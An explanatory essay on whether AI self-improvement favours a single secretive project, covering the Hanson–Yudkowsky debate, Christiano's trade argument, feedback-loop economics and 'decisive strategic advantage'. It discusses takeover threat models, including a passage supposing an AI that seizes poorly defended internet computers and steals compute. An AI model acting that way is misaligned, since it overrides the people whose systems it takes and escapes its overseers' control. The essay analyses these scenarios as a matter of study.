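# Does AI self-improvement favour an isolated project, and what does secrecy cost it?

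## What it means for an AI project to isolate itself

AI developers now use AI to build better AI, so each improvement can speed up the next. In 2014 the economist Robin Hanson pointed out a dilemma for any project that hopes to pull ahead this way. If it isolates itself and keeps its improvements internal, others can't build on them, but it also gives up revenue that would help it grow.

In this debate, a project is one organisation or state programme that develops AI under a single command. The wider world is everyone else, including rival developers, chip makers, universities and customers, who trade with and learn from one another. If using AI to advance AI research favours the project, one company or government might get far ahead of the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* prompted Hanson's remark, used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead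 large enough to allow complete world domination.

The feedback already exists in a mild form. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic, writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the company's share prospectus and concluded that "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, is the core of its business plan. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, noted in 2026 that some writers apply the phrase to any feedback, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no humans.

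### What AI research consumes

An AI project's main inputs are ideas, skilled labour, compute (chips and the time they spend running) and money. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) divide compute by whether it trains the final model, runs experiments, or runs finished models that help with the research. They cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. By that estimate, most of the compute went into finding out which ideas work. Secrecy has value because a rival who learns a working idea can skip much of that search.

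The ideas are mostly ways to get more from the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. It is less clear how far labour can substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues judge the findings inconclusive. If AI can replace researchers but nothing can replace experiments, a project with a million AI researchers would soon have more ideas than it had the compute to test.

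Money buys the other inputs. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.29 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At least $5.93 billion of that spending went to training, research and internal use, and $2.38 billion to serving paying customers. The company runs all its compute as one shared pool, and customers want more than the pool can supply. Serving them therefore helps fund future chips but leaves less compute for research now.

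Better AI can feed back into its own development in several ways. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes a software loop (AI finds better algorithms), a chip technology loop (AI designs better chips) and a chip production loop (AI and robots make more chips). Cunningham and colleagues add a revenue loop, in which a better model earns more money, which pays for chips and data that make the next model better.

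Isolation leaves the software loop, in which AI improves AI software, intact. It weakens the loops that run through chip technology and chip production, because a project that buys its chips from others needs a way to pay for them. If the software loop alone speeds up progress on a roughly fixed stock of chips, this is called a software intelligence explosion. Forethought estimates that better software could multiply effective compute (what the chips achieve, measured in terms of today's software) by about ten trillion before it reaches physical limits. Better chip technology might multiply it by another million, and more production on Earth by a further hundred thousand. These are guesses about distant limits, but if they are anywhere near right, an isolated project keeps the loop with the most room for improvement.

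### Publishing, selling access and isolation

A project with a new improvement can choose from at least three policies, which differ in what rivals learn and what the project earns.

An AI project can publish its method, as a cook might print a recipe in the newspaper. Anyone may then make the dish, improve it and open a restaurant. The cook gains a reputation and perhaps some useful letters from readers, but has no special claim on the profits.

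By selling access to a model, an AI company can earn revenue and still keep its methods secret. Anthropic's customers pay by the token, a small unit of the text that a model reads and writes, or by monthly subscription, as the Hindustan Times explained in *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build frontier AI* (2026). They can use the model without learning how Anthropic built it. A leak, meaning any unwanted spread of a method, can come from spies or departing staff under any policy. Selling access adds another route, called distillation, in which a rival buys access and trains its own model on the answers.

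An isolated AI project keeps both its method and the use of that method in-house. It might still earn something by trading shares or designing drugs with a model that no outsider touches, just as a farmer who keeps a better plough secret can still sell the grain. Hanson's dilemma is more severe the further these earnings fall short of what customers would have paid for the model itself.

Much of the debate does not distinguish between these policies. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses a simple model in which projects choose only whether to make each innovation public or private, and selling is one of the ways a private innovation gets out. Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* groups free sharing with licensing for a fee. Hoffman argues that either would let anyone assemble a leading AI whenever doing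 so was profitable, which makes a single winner unlikely, whereas secret algorithms could give the leading project a substantial advantage.

Yet Hoffman's own mathematics shows why secrecy and isolation should be treated separately. Suppose a project can buy hardware but must write its own algorithms, and the two contribute equally to its intelligence. To grow as fast as possible, it should spend half its effort on its algorithms and half on earning money for hardware, even if hardware prices fall or the AI's work becomes more valuable. Such a project keeps all its methods secret but still trades constantly with the outside world.

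### Three ways for the feedback to run

Bostrom offered a simple account of how fast a system can improve itself. The pace of improvement equals the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", his word for how much effort the next unit of intelligence takes. Once the system does most of the work on itself, the effort grows with its own intelligence. Hoffman puts the possibilities into one equation:

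dI/dt = A·I^a

Here, I is the level of the project's AI, dI/dt is how fast that level rises, and A is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent a measures how much the current level helps with the next step. The table shows how long each doubling takes for a project that starts at level 1 and at first improves by 10% a year (A = 0.1).

| Returns to improvement | Exponent a | Level 1 to 2 | Level 2 to 4 | Level 4 to 8 |
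|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | ½ | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| Constant | 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| Increasing | 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

When *a* is below 1, the project keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When *a* equals 1, growth is exponential. When *a* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in the bottom row the level would reach infinity after exactly ten years.

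In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord treats the equation's infinity as a sign that some limit missing from the equation must take over first. He also points out that the equation leaves out the time each cycle of self-improvement takes. Unless that time shrinks towards zero, growth can outpace any exponential but cannot reach infinity by a fixed date. This constraint applies to a project that needs three months to train and test each new model.

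The exponent can also be used to describe what a project loses by isolating itself. Cunningham and colleagues measure each loop by its elasticities, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. In their full model, progress accelerates without outside help when the software loop and the loops through revenue together exceed 1. Their equations can describe a whole economy or a single firm. If a firm sells nothing, the revenue terms drop out, and the software loop must exceed 1 on its own for progress to accelerate in this way.

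Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.8 and the revenue loops add 0.4. Together they exceed the threshold of 1, so the project accelerates if it sells its products. If it isolates itself, it slows down unless investors or a government replace the lost revenue. With a software loop of strength 1.1, an isolated project would still accelerate, but it would progress more slowly than if it sold its products. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues in September 2026 put the software loop below the threshold but getting stronger.

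### Speed is not concentration

None of this favours any particular project. Suppose two projects follow the bottom row of the table, one a year behind the other, and each unit of I stands for a hundred useful innovations. After five years the leader has 200 and the follower 167. After nine years the leader has 1,000 and the follower 500, but the follower is still exactly one year behind.

The example contains two kinds of lead. An idea lead is how many more useful innovations the leader has than a rival, here 33 and then 500. A time lead is how long the rival needs to reach the leader's present level, here one year throughout. Kokotajlo confused the two in his 2019 argument, as he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, and correcting the mistake changed his conclusion. Ord means the idea lead when he warns that feedback widens the gap between a leading AI and a rival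 a few months behind, and so makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The time lead also grows only if the feedback works better inside the project than outside it.

Progress can therefore be very fast without being concentrated in one project. Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months, but he doubts that one small project could outpace everyone else. Progress could also be slow but concentrated, with one project gradually pulling ahead of a field that hardly advances.

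Sharing can determine whether the feedback sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models several research organisations that learn from one another and shows that the group can amplify its gains when no member could do so alone. For illustration, suppose each improvement at one of two projects leads to further improvements worth 0.7 of the original at the same project and 0.4 at the other. Without exchange, a gain of 1 leads to a gain of 0.7, then 0.49, and so on towards zero. If the projects share their improvements, each round's total gain is 10% larger than the last, because 0.7 and 0.4 add up to 1.1.

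If one project stops sharing but keeps learning from the other, then in the same calculation its gains no longer reach the other project and return improved, so the amplification dies away in both. The project that stopped sharing still receives 0.4 of whatever the other finds while giving nothing back, so it slows down less and moves ahead. Isolation can therefore raise a project's share of progress while lowering the total. Burtsev's model covers small gains around an existing trend and leaves out money, so it can't be used to determine which effect matters more.

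### Who has held which position

The dispute began in 2008, when Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve itself until the world could no longer control it, and he defended the idea at length in 2013. Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form a year later. He thought a takeoff lasting days, months or a few years was more likely than a slow one, and that a single project would probably end up ahead of all the others unless developers had collaborated widely beforehand. Hanson answered that, for this to happen, one project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined.

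Later writers mostly took positions in between. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected something like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times as fast and spread over many competitors. Kokotajlo accepted that forecast in 2019 but still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, because it could fund itself with investors' money and keep its ideas secret. By early 2021 he had withdrawn a central step of the argument. Christiano granted that a major nation, though not a company, might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

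## The view that the wider world outpaces any isolated project

In November 2008 Hanson asked his blog's readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists considering an odd business plan. A company called UberTool has chosen a set of tools that are good for improving one another, and it plans to spend millions on improving them over many rounds. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main advances for its own toolmakers and enter the market only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

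*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the post and the long argument that followed. ("Foom" is their word for a sudden explosion in the power of a single AI.) Hanson accepted that tools improve tools, but he regarded such cycles as an ordinary source of growth that usually runs out quickly. He thought at most three had ever changed the growth rate of the world economy, and the big changes he had in mind were the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that farming was too low a standard, but that if UberTool really had a much larger innovation than farming, he saw no reason for its effect to be smaller than farming's.

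The nearest real case Hanson could find was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and then led a skilled team that worked on the plan for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. A few years later Engelbart lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. The tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that even seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. He thought a good tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually build up in a large community of people who make and use such tools.

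Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence about secrecy than it might seem, because he showed his best work publicly. The case does test whether a small team with excellent tools can outrun its field, but the team also ran short of money, so nobody can tell how far a richer one would have got. Yudkowsky thought the crucial difference between Engelbart's project and AI was that Engelbart's tools never changed the human brains that did the inventing, whereas an AI might redesign the mind that does the inventing.

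### The argument in four premises

Hanson gave the argument its general form in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had drawn a graph on which one project's AI rises past the ability of a single human and then past that of all humanity, while the lines for the human and for humanity stay flat. Hanson wanted to know why everyone else would stand still. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

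1. A project that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources can overtake the world only if it innovates faster than everyone else put together.
2. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but it does so almost as much outside the project as inside.
3. By isolating itself, a project prevents others from building on its gains, but it also gives up revenue that would help it to grow.
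4. An AI that is good at a wide range of tasks needs thousands of good parts, which is more innovation than one small project can produce.

Hanson concluded that no single project was likely to go from negligible to dominant within weeks. He accepts that growth may become very fast, and objects only to the idea that it would all happen in one small part of the world.

### Innovating faster than everyone else

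Some arithmetic shows what the first premise requires. A project with a thousandth of the world's productive capacity must double about ten more times than the world does to draw level with it. To do this in ten weeks while the world economy doubles every fifteen years, the project must grow nearly 800 times as fast as everyone else. But if AI has already sped up the world economy so that it doubles every two months, a project that doubles every month is growing only twice as fast and still draws level in 20 months. Hanson's argument is therefore very strong against a takeover in weeks by a project in a slow-growing world, but much weaker against a moderate advantage that lasts.

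The premise also leaves out what a project can take from others for free. An isolated project, in the sense used here, keeps its own work secret but can still read published papers and download free software. Suppose the world publishes a hundred improvements a month and the project finds five more in secret. If the project uses all 105, it moves ahead of anyone who has only the hundred, whereas Hanson's comparison sets only its own five against the hundred. The size of this advantage depends on how much of the world's innovation is free. Hanson noted that teams usually sell access to their improvements, and a project without revenue can't buy much.

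### Feedback inside and outside a project

The second premise depends on how large a gap the word "almost" allows. Suppose each round of better AI tools makes the project 30% more productive and the rest of the world 25% more productive. The project then gains 4% on the world with each round, so if it starts at a thousandth of the world's capacity, it needs about 176 rounds to catch up. If the rest of the world gains only 5% from each round, the project needs about 32. At three months a round, catching up takes about 44 years in the first case and eight in the second.

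There is some evidence that outsiders can make good use of a leading company's AI. In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reports on Locus, a system from the company Intology that runs on Anthropic's model Opus 5. Intology tried it on PostTrainBench, a test that gives an AI system a freely downloadable model and measures how much the system improves it. Locus scored 44.7%, against 34.1% for Opus 5 without special equipment and 41.8% for another model, Fable 5. The highest score in March 2026 was 23.2%. With more compute, Locus also trained versions of a small Chinese model, Qwen3-1.7B, that beat the official version released by its human developers.

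So a company that didn't make Opus 5 could get better AI research out of it than the model produces on its own. Anthropic may have better equipment of its own, and improving a small model is far from building a new frontier one. Locus also depends on Anthropic's willingness to sell. If Anthropic had kept Opus 5 to itself, Intology would have had to start from someone else's model. The feedback works well outside a leading project partly because leading projects aren't isolated, and if one of them withdrew, the damage to the others would depend on how good the remaining models were. Encouragingly, Hanson wrote in *Foom Update* (May 2022) that the best AI systems were then not much better than the second and third best.

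Hanson gave another reason to expect the wider world to outpace an isolated project in a 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, who published extracts with commentary as *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*. Hanson said that innovation consists of invention and diffusion, and that diffusion typically matters more. He also said that it is hard for small parts of the world to grow much faster than the whole, and that they mostly grow by trading with the rest. Shapira thought the importance of diffusion favoured a single powerful AI, because a discovery could spread from one part of it to another in under a millisecond.

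Suppose a hundred firms each find one improvement a month, while an isolated project finds ten. Together, the firms find ten times as many as the project. But if each firm can adopt only five of the others' improvements a month, it gains six in all, fewer than the project's ten. If each can adopt 20, it gains 21 and is well ahead. Hanson compares the project with the world's total, but no firm can use all of that total. Shapira's point would therefore matter a lot if ideas kept moving between firms at human speed. AI agents that read, test and adapt other people's work could also speed up that movement, at least where the owners allow it.

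Some kinds of learning do move more easily within a project than between projects. If two neural networks share their early training, engineers can average their weights (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) to get a network that combines what both have learned. Two companies that train their language models separately from scratch can't do this. They can exchange outputs, papers and staff, but that takes longer.

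### Why a project would sell its innovations

Hanson spent only two sentences on the revenue an isolated project loses. Christiano developed the point into an argument about how firms compete in a 2019 reply to Kokotajlo, who had proposed that a leading project could lengthen its lead by using everyone's public innovations and hoarding its own. Christiano argued that most projects also rely on other people's *private* innovations, which they get by trading. A chip company doesn't publish its designs, but anyone with enough money can buy the chips. Even a project that hoards more secrets than anyone else needs the secrets of others in this indirect form, and it has to sell something to pay for them.

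Christiano argued that a company lets others use its inventions because they pay, and the money allows it to invent more. A project that refuses to sell will end up with fewer inventions and less compute than its ordinary competitors. He thought it would fall behind even if every idea in the world were public, because projects would still need physical capital. In his view, AI progress depended less on rare clever people talking to one another than on compute, energy, data and other software, most of which a project has to buy. The ambitious AI projects of 2019 hardly traded with the rest of the world, which he attributed to their having made little of value so far. Once they had something useful, he expected those that traded to progress far faster than those that used it only in-house.

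Selling also helps the buyers, some of whom are rivals. Suppose a project and its rivals would each improve by 20% a year if the project kept its technology to itself. If it sells, the extra money raises its own rate to 30%, and the use of its technology raises the rivals' rate to 25%. The project pulls ahead by 4% a year. But if the sale raises the rivals' rate to 35%, the project loses ground, even though it improves faster than it would have alone. A firm that wants profits should sell in both cases, but a firm that wants above all to be first should sell in the second case only if it can charge its rivals enough, or restrict their use tightly enough, that they gain less than it does.

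Christiano's argument is therefore stronger when customers use AI for ordinary business, such as writing reports or answering the telephone, than when they use it to build competing AI. He acknowledged that the argument had to allow for leaks, spying and market frictions, and that it applied only until a project made up a large fraction of the world. Kokotajlo's main reply was that investors or a rich parent company could fund a project for years without sales.

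Kokotajlo also asked whether one project might win simply by having the most compute. Christiano distinguished two cases. To have more compute than all the others combined, a project would need a large part of the world's spending, and would look more like a coalition of states than a company. A project might instead have more than any single rival while using only a small part of the world's supply. But if scale were so valuable, investors should already have paid for an even bigger project, and only a gigantic market failure would explain why they hadn't. This assumes that investors can see the value early enough to act on it, which would be hard if the value lies in methods that the project is hiding.

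The trade argument also requires that a project keep needing what other people sell. Shapira made this point in the written commentary on the debate, using the example of horses, which shared in the economy's growth only while people needed them for transport. An AI project that could make its own chips, power stations and robots would have much less reason to trade, though no company is near that point today.

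### The exception for major states

Christiano made an exception for major states, which he thought would tend to need less time to pull ahead if economic and technological progress accelerated.

The exception follows from his own reasoning. A country with a quarter of the world's output has to triple its output relative to everyone else's to match the rest of the world, whereas the project with a thousandth has to multiply its relative output by 999. The country also contains many firms, universities and customers that can trade with one another, so it can keep innovations from foreigners without losing the gains from domestic trade. It can also fund AI research from taxes. A state programme that cut itself off from its own country's industry would lose some of these advantages, but it would still have tax funding.

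Christiano's more recent forecast further challenges the trade argument. In his three-lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two, as it automates AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. He thinks this could soon produce billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything. Revenue helps a project grow only once it has been turned into chips in a working data centre, which can take years. If the decisive improvements arrive sooner than that, a project has less to lose by refusing to sell during the period that matters. But a project that has been selling for several years by then will start with more chips than one that has been hiding.

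### What widens or narrows the gap between competitors

Hanson never claimed that competitors always stay close together. Four days after the UberTool post, he published a list of factors that affect how far the best firm in an industry is ahead of the others, using makers of lawnmowers and mobile phones as examples. The list grew to fifteen after Yudkowsky and other readers commented. The table lists the six most relevant to isolation, and its last column applies them to an AI project that withdraws from trade.

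| Hanson's factor | Effect on the gap | What isolation does |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors have unequal resources | Widens it | Costs the project its sales revenue |
| Earlier wins make later wins easier | Widens it | Keeps the benefit of each win inside |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Widens it | Makes a single secret worth more |
| Firms need inputs from one another | Narrows it | Leaves suppliers and customers with less of the gain |
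| Information leaks to competitors | Narrows it | Closes some of the routes |
| Competitors share standards | Narrows it, since leaked information is easier to use | Lets the project's methods drift away from everyone else's |

Nearly all the entries in the last column make the results of different projects more unequal, but that doesn't mean the isolated project does best. A team that stops exchanging findings with its field may discover something nobody else has, or it may spend two years on a method that outsiders abandoned after a month. Isolation makes both more likely, and the two would look much the same from the outside for a long time.

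Hanson used the list to explain why the pioneers of farming and industry gained much smaller advantages over everyone else than our form of life did, which seems to have eliminated every other form that may once have existed on Earth. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking much more easily, in part because people shared more standards. He thought this was a good sign for the future.

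Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added several. One was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He focused mostly on this and on cumulative advantage. Another was how competitors think about the prize. Scientists who expect a fair share of the credit will show one another their results, and Engelbart had little reason to hide the mouse from his colleagues. Teams that each hope to be first to an enormous prize will share much less. Everyone in such a race may think it sensible to refuse to sell, even though Christiano found this refusal so costly.

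Lastly, Yudkowsky added that one user can keep others from using some resources. Any number of firms can use a good design unless a patent prevents them, but an AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs. Hanson and Christiano both assume that a project has to pay for its inputs. An AI that steals its compute doesn't need revenue to buy it, although it can hardly keep its activities secret for long once the owners notice.

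### Many parts or one general model

The fourth premise has held up least well. In 2014 Hanson described intelligence as the ability to do many different mental tasks, which brains and computers perform by combining many modules, each good at its own job. On this view, there is no single place to improve it. He compared the hope that one project might invent superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 imagining that a lone blacksmith could forge "industry", wave it about in the town square and command everyone to bow. Industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

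Developers now train one large network on text, code and images, and the same network learns to translate, write programs and answer medical questions. When a project finds a better way to train such a model, many of its abilities tend to improve together. A small team that discovered a much better method would not need a separate discovery for each task, as it would in Hanson's account.

The small insights of a large community still matter, but they now reach a model mainly through its training data, which contain the writing and code of millions of people. An isolated project can collect much of this material without selling anything, so in this respect general models have made isolation less of a disadvantage.

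Hanson's premise, though, combines a claim about how AI systems are built with one about how progress happens. Even if a general model has no separate module for each task, its developers may still need hundreds of separate improvements in data, training and hardware. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as the sum of many little things. Others attribute most of the difference to more compute. Neither account favours an isolated project, since the first implies that it needs many researchers or very good AI ones, and the second that it needs money. Such a project would benefit more from one big idea that nobody else has.

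Hanson calls progress of that kind "lumpy", and he and Yudkowsky argued over whether AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google's DeepMind announced in 2017, was an example. It used nothing people had written about the game and played better than its predecessors, which had learned from humans. Yudkowsky took it as strong evidence for his side. Hanson answered in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018) that one large earthquake shouldn't much change an estimate of how large earthquakes usually are. He conceded that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence.

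Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. Big advances attract more citations than small ones, and in most disciplines citations follow nearly the same curve once they are divided by the discipline's average. If AI progress were unusually lumpy, a few AI papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations, but Hanson expected to find nothing unusual. He held to this view in 2019 in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, saying that citations are not lumpy in any academic field and that most innovation is lots of little things.

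Hanson noticed a weakness in the test within days. Scientists may cite papers according to their rank within a field, in which case the curve would look the same however much the advances varied in size. The test is also of little use here because a method that a project keeps secret collects no citations. A reader of the post raised a further problem, using the example of the first atomic bomb. Many small improvements preceded it, and each added nothing to the explosive power that anyone could achieve, but together they took it from zero to about 22,000 tons of TNT. Gradual progress in the laboratory can therefore change the balance of power suddenly.

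### How Hanson has answered

Hanson discussed large, unified systems in *How Lumpy AI Services?* in February 2019. The engineer Eric Drexler had just proposed that advanced AI would consist of many specialised services, often from different firms. The AI researcher Rohin Shah disagreed. He argued that deep learning had already shown, in computer vision and language, that a system trained end to end works better than one engineers assemble from parts. He expected a single general agent to beat a collection of services at most tasks once someone could build one.

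Hanson replied that even the best learning systems at the time had a lot of internal structure, and that systems with a much wider scope would need more. He saw a parallel with Marx and Engels, who expected a single monopolist to end up controlling each industry. Economists have since found that firms do best when they make the things that need close coordination with their main decisions and buy most other things. He thought people had overestimated how easily huge firms would form and were now making the same mistake about huge pieces of software.

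Shah has so far been closer to right than Hanson about language models. The comparison with firms still partly holds, because a company can train a single general model while buying its chips, electricity and much of its data from others. But Hanson needed the stronger claim that many parties would build the model itself, and each of the leading models comes from a single company.

In 2014 he recalled that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture, the overall design of a system, make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. By 2022, in *Foom Update*, he granted that the new large models suggested that architecture matters substantially, though not obviously more than in most earlier AI. He still thought foom unlikely, partly because these systems had done "basically zero" self-improvement. That reason no longer holds, now that Claude writes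 most of Anthropic's code and systems such as Locus train other models.

After the release of ChatGPT, Hanson put more emphasis on secrecy. He wrote in *AI Risk Again* (2023) that one small venture could outgrow the rest of the world only if it both stumbled on an extremely powerful innovation and prevented others from using it while it grew. The venture would also have to manage the enormous coordination problems that would arise inside it. He allowed that the human, farming and industrial revolutions may each have had a single underlying innovation. But those were the three biggest innovations in history, and in each case large parts of the existing world took part in the explosion.

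This argument doesn't require AI to have thousands of separate modules, so the success of general models doesn't undermine it, but it does require that secrets get out. Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears*, lists three things that are each quite rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve a broad range of abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, all three would coincide once in a thousand cases. But a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the first two probably go together, because an AI that became good at improving itself would make both fast and broad gains. If those two always occurred together, the chance of all three would be one in a hundred. Long secrecy might also be connected with them, since a project with such an advance would have a strong reason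 to hide it, though its rivals would have an equally strong reason to look for it.

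## The view that self-improvement stays inside one project

Hanson treats secrecy as something a project must work to maintain. Yudkowsky thought the gains from self-improvement would mostly stay in the project that produced them, even if nobody tried to hide them. He expected that an AI redesigning itself would make changes that suited only its own design, need less and less from suppliers, and work too fast for anyone to buy or copy the results. Bostrom argues more simply that if self-improvement takes less time from start to finish than the nearest rival needs to catch up, only one project will go through it.

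### How much of the loop a project owns

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed in their debate that an ordinary company can't get far ahead of the rest of the world by keeping its tools to itself. By Yudkowsky's arithmetic, if a company creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a tool that makes its staff 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%, because the other 99% still arrives from outside at the same pace. If the company created 80% of the progress it uses, the same tool would speed it up by 40%.

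Yudkowsky thought AI would bring nearly all of the self-improvement loop inside one project, because an AI that redesigned its own mind could use the better mind to look for the next improvement. He knew that early attempts had stalled. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for a machine, can make itself faster once, but repeating the process brings no further gain. Eurisko, an early AI program that modified its own rules of thumb, found a few further changes and then stopped.

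He thought, however, that once an AI understood AI research as well as its developers did, it might go far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours. He considered smooth improvement at a pace people could follow unlikely, because diminishing returns would need to have exactly the right strength to prevent both a stall and an explosion.

Hanson answered that earlier innovations had also opened up new ways to grow, so Yudkowsky had to show why this one was so different. In 2010 Hanson wrote a parody in which geniuses discover a deep theory of cities, build a perfect one and use its wealth to enslave everybody else. Nobody worries about this, because building a good city means getting many details right. He thought the same was true of minds, so they would also improve gradually.

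Yudkowsky listed some outcomes that shouldn't happen if he was right. In one, developers push an AI that hardly modifies itself to roughly human level, then to the level of a very smart human and a little beyond, and it keeps getting smoothly better. Much of this has happened. AI has automated a good deal of mathematics, and Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but getting there has taken years. Today's models also don't rewrite themselves. A trained network is billions of numbers that nobody knows how to edit line by line, so AI systems contribute to AI research much as people do, by writing code, running experiments and training a successor. The last part of the prediction is still open, because Yudkowsky expected the real jump only when AI could do AI research without human help.

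### Why improvements might not transfer

Yudkowsky argued that two AIs would have trouble sharing what they learned, even if both ran the same code. If each formed its own concept of an apple on first seeing one, and built further knowledge on that concept, their thoughts would be in different languages. Passing knowledge between them would be harder still if their designs also differed. He pointed out that AI developers in 2008 sometimes downloaded standard sets of examples, but almost never bought what another program had learned from them, because it was easier to let their own program learn everything again.

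He thought the same of changes to an AI's code. A better way to retrieve memories is useful to another AI only if that AI stores its memories in a similar way. Some general algorithms would be worth selling, but the buyer would have to understand them and fit them into its own design. An AI that could do this could probably also do AI research, so by then the explosion would already have begun.

Suppose an AI finds a hundred improvements to itself, each making it 1% more capable. Together they make it 2.7 times as capable. If only ten work in a rival's design, the rival becomes about 10% more capable, even if the project publishes all hundred. If ninety work, the rival becomes 2.4 times as capable and nearly keeps up. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds only if most of the gains are specific to one design.

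Hanson replied that new technologies start out in many different forms and then converge. Inventors once tried steam-powered cars, for example, and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. He thought the AI designs of 2008 were incompatible because visionaries had made them, whereas commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share their work. Loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that can build on one another's improvements.

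In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) still expected a local intelligence explosion, but Hanson's argument and the example of chess programs had moved him significantly towards taking a shared one seriously. Chess programs had improved faster because their developers had begun to publish their code.

Hanson has turned out to be mostly right about convergence. The leading language models are variants of one basic design, the transformer, and a better way to prepare data or run the training usually helps more than one of them. Locus is particularly hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view, because it runs on an Anthropic model but improved a model from another company. Distillation also avoids the problem of the apple, because the rival's model learns from the original model's answers and doesn't need access to the concepts behind them.

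Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about how AI systems acquire what they know. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could create human-level intelligence. Developers have since come close to doing this, although the data contain an enormous amount of human knowledge, which Hanson had said an AI would need to inherit. The leading companies still train their own models from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Smaller developers often start from a free model such as Qwen, and so inherit what another system has learned.

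### Nations and species

One objection to Yudkowsky's view comes from history. Knowledge helps people find more knowledge, so the country that knows most should have pulled further and further ahead, but this hasn't happened. Yudkowsky answered that knowledge spreads between countries. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already discovered. At those rates, the faster-growing economy would catch up in 29 years if it started with a quarter of the other's output.

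He contrasted this with human ancestors, who kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees. Human genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool, so chimpanzees couldn't use them to catch up. If genes had passed freely between the two, humans would not have gained such a lead, however strongly one improvement led to the next.

So Hanson and Yudkowsky agree on why nations stay close together, but disagree about whether AI projects are more like nations or species. Competing AI companies look much more like nations, because they hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and can try one another's products, whereas chimpanzees couldn't acquire human genes. AI systems might become as separate as species if they did nearly all the research themselves, in forms that other systems couldn't use. But systems that write ordinary code and train ordinary networks haven't moved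 far in that direction.

The comparison with chimpanzees has another weakness. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of a later dispute, reports Christiano's reply that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Some fairly simple changes might have made them much better at both, but there was little selection pressure to produce those changes early. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities, so they are less likely to leave such a large and easy gain for one project to find.

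Hanson also objected more generally that people should test new theories on nearby cases before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky asked how anyone using only ideas tested on what came before could have foreseen the rise of humans. Hanson granted that an observer might not have had enough evidence to foresee it.

Yudkowsky thought ordinary people would be left behind even if AI projects shared everything, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. He compared humanity to a country where no one can invest or adopt new technology. On this view, mainly other AI systems would keep up with a leading project, and people would share in the gains only if they owned such systems or the systems cared about them.

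### Doing without suppliers

Like Shapira, Yudkowsky thought a project might stop needing what others sell, which would undercut Christiano's argument from trade. He imagined someone sending a modern computer back to 1950. Its new owner probably couldn't use it to take over the world, because nobody in 1950 could make more of its chips. But the owner of a machine that could build almost anything out of atoms, including copies of itself, wouldn't depend on outside suppliers.

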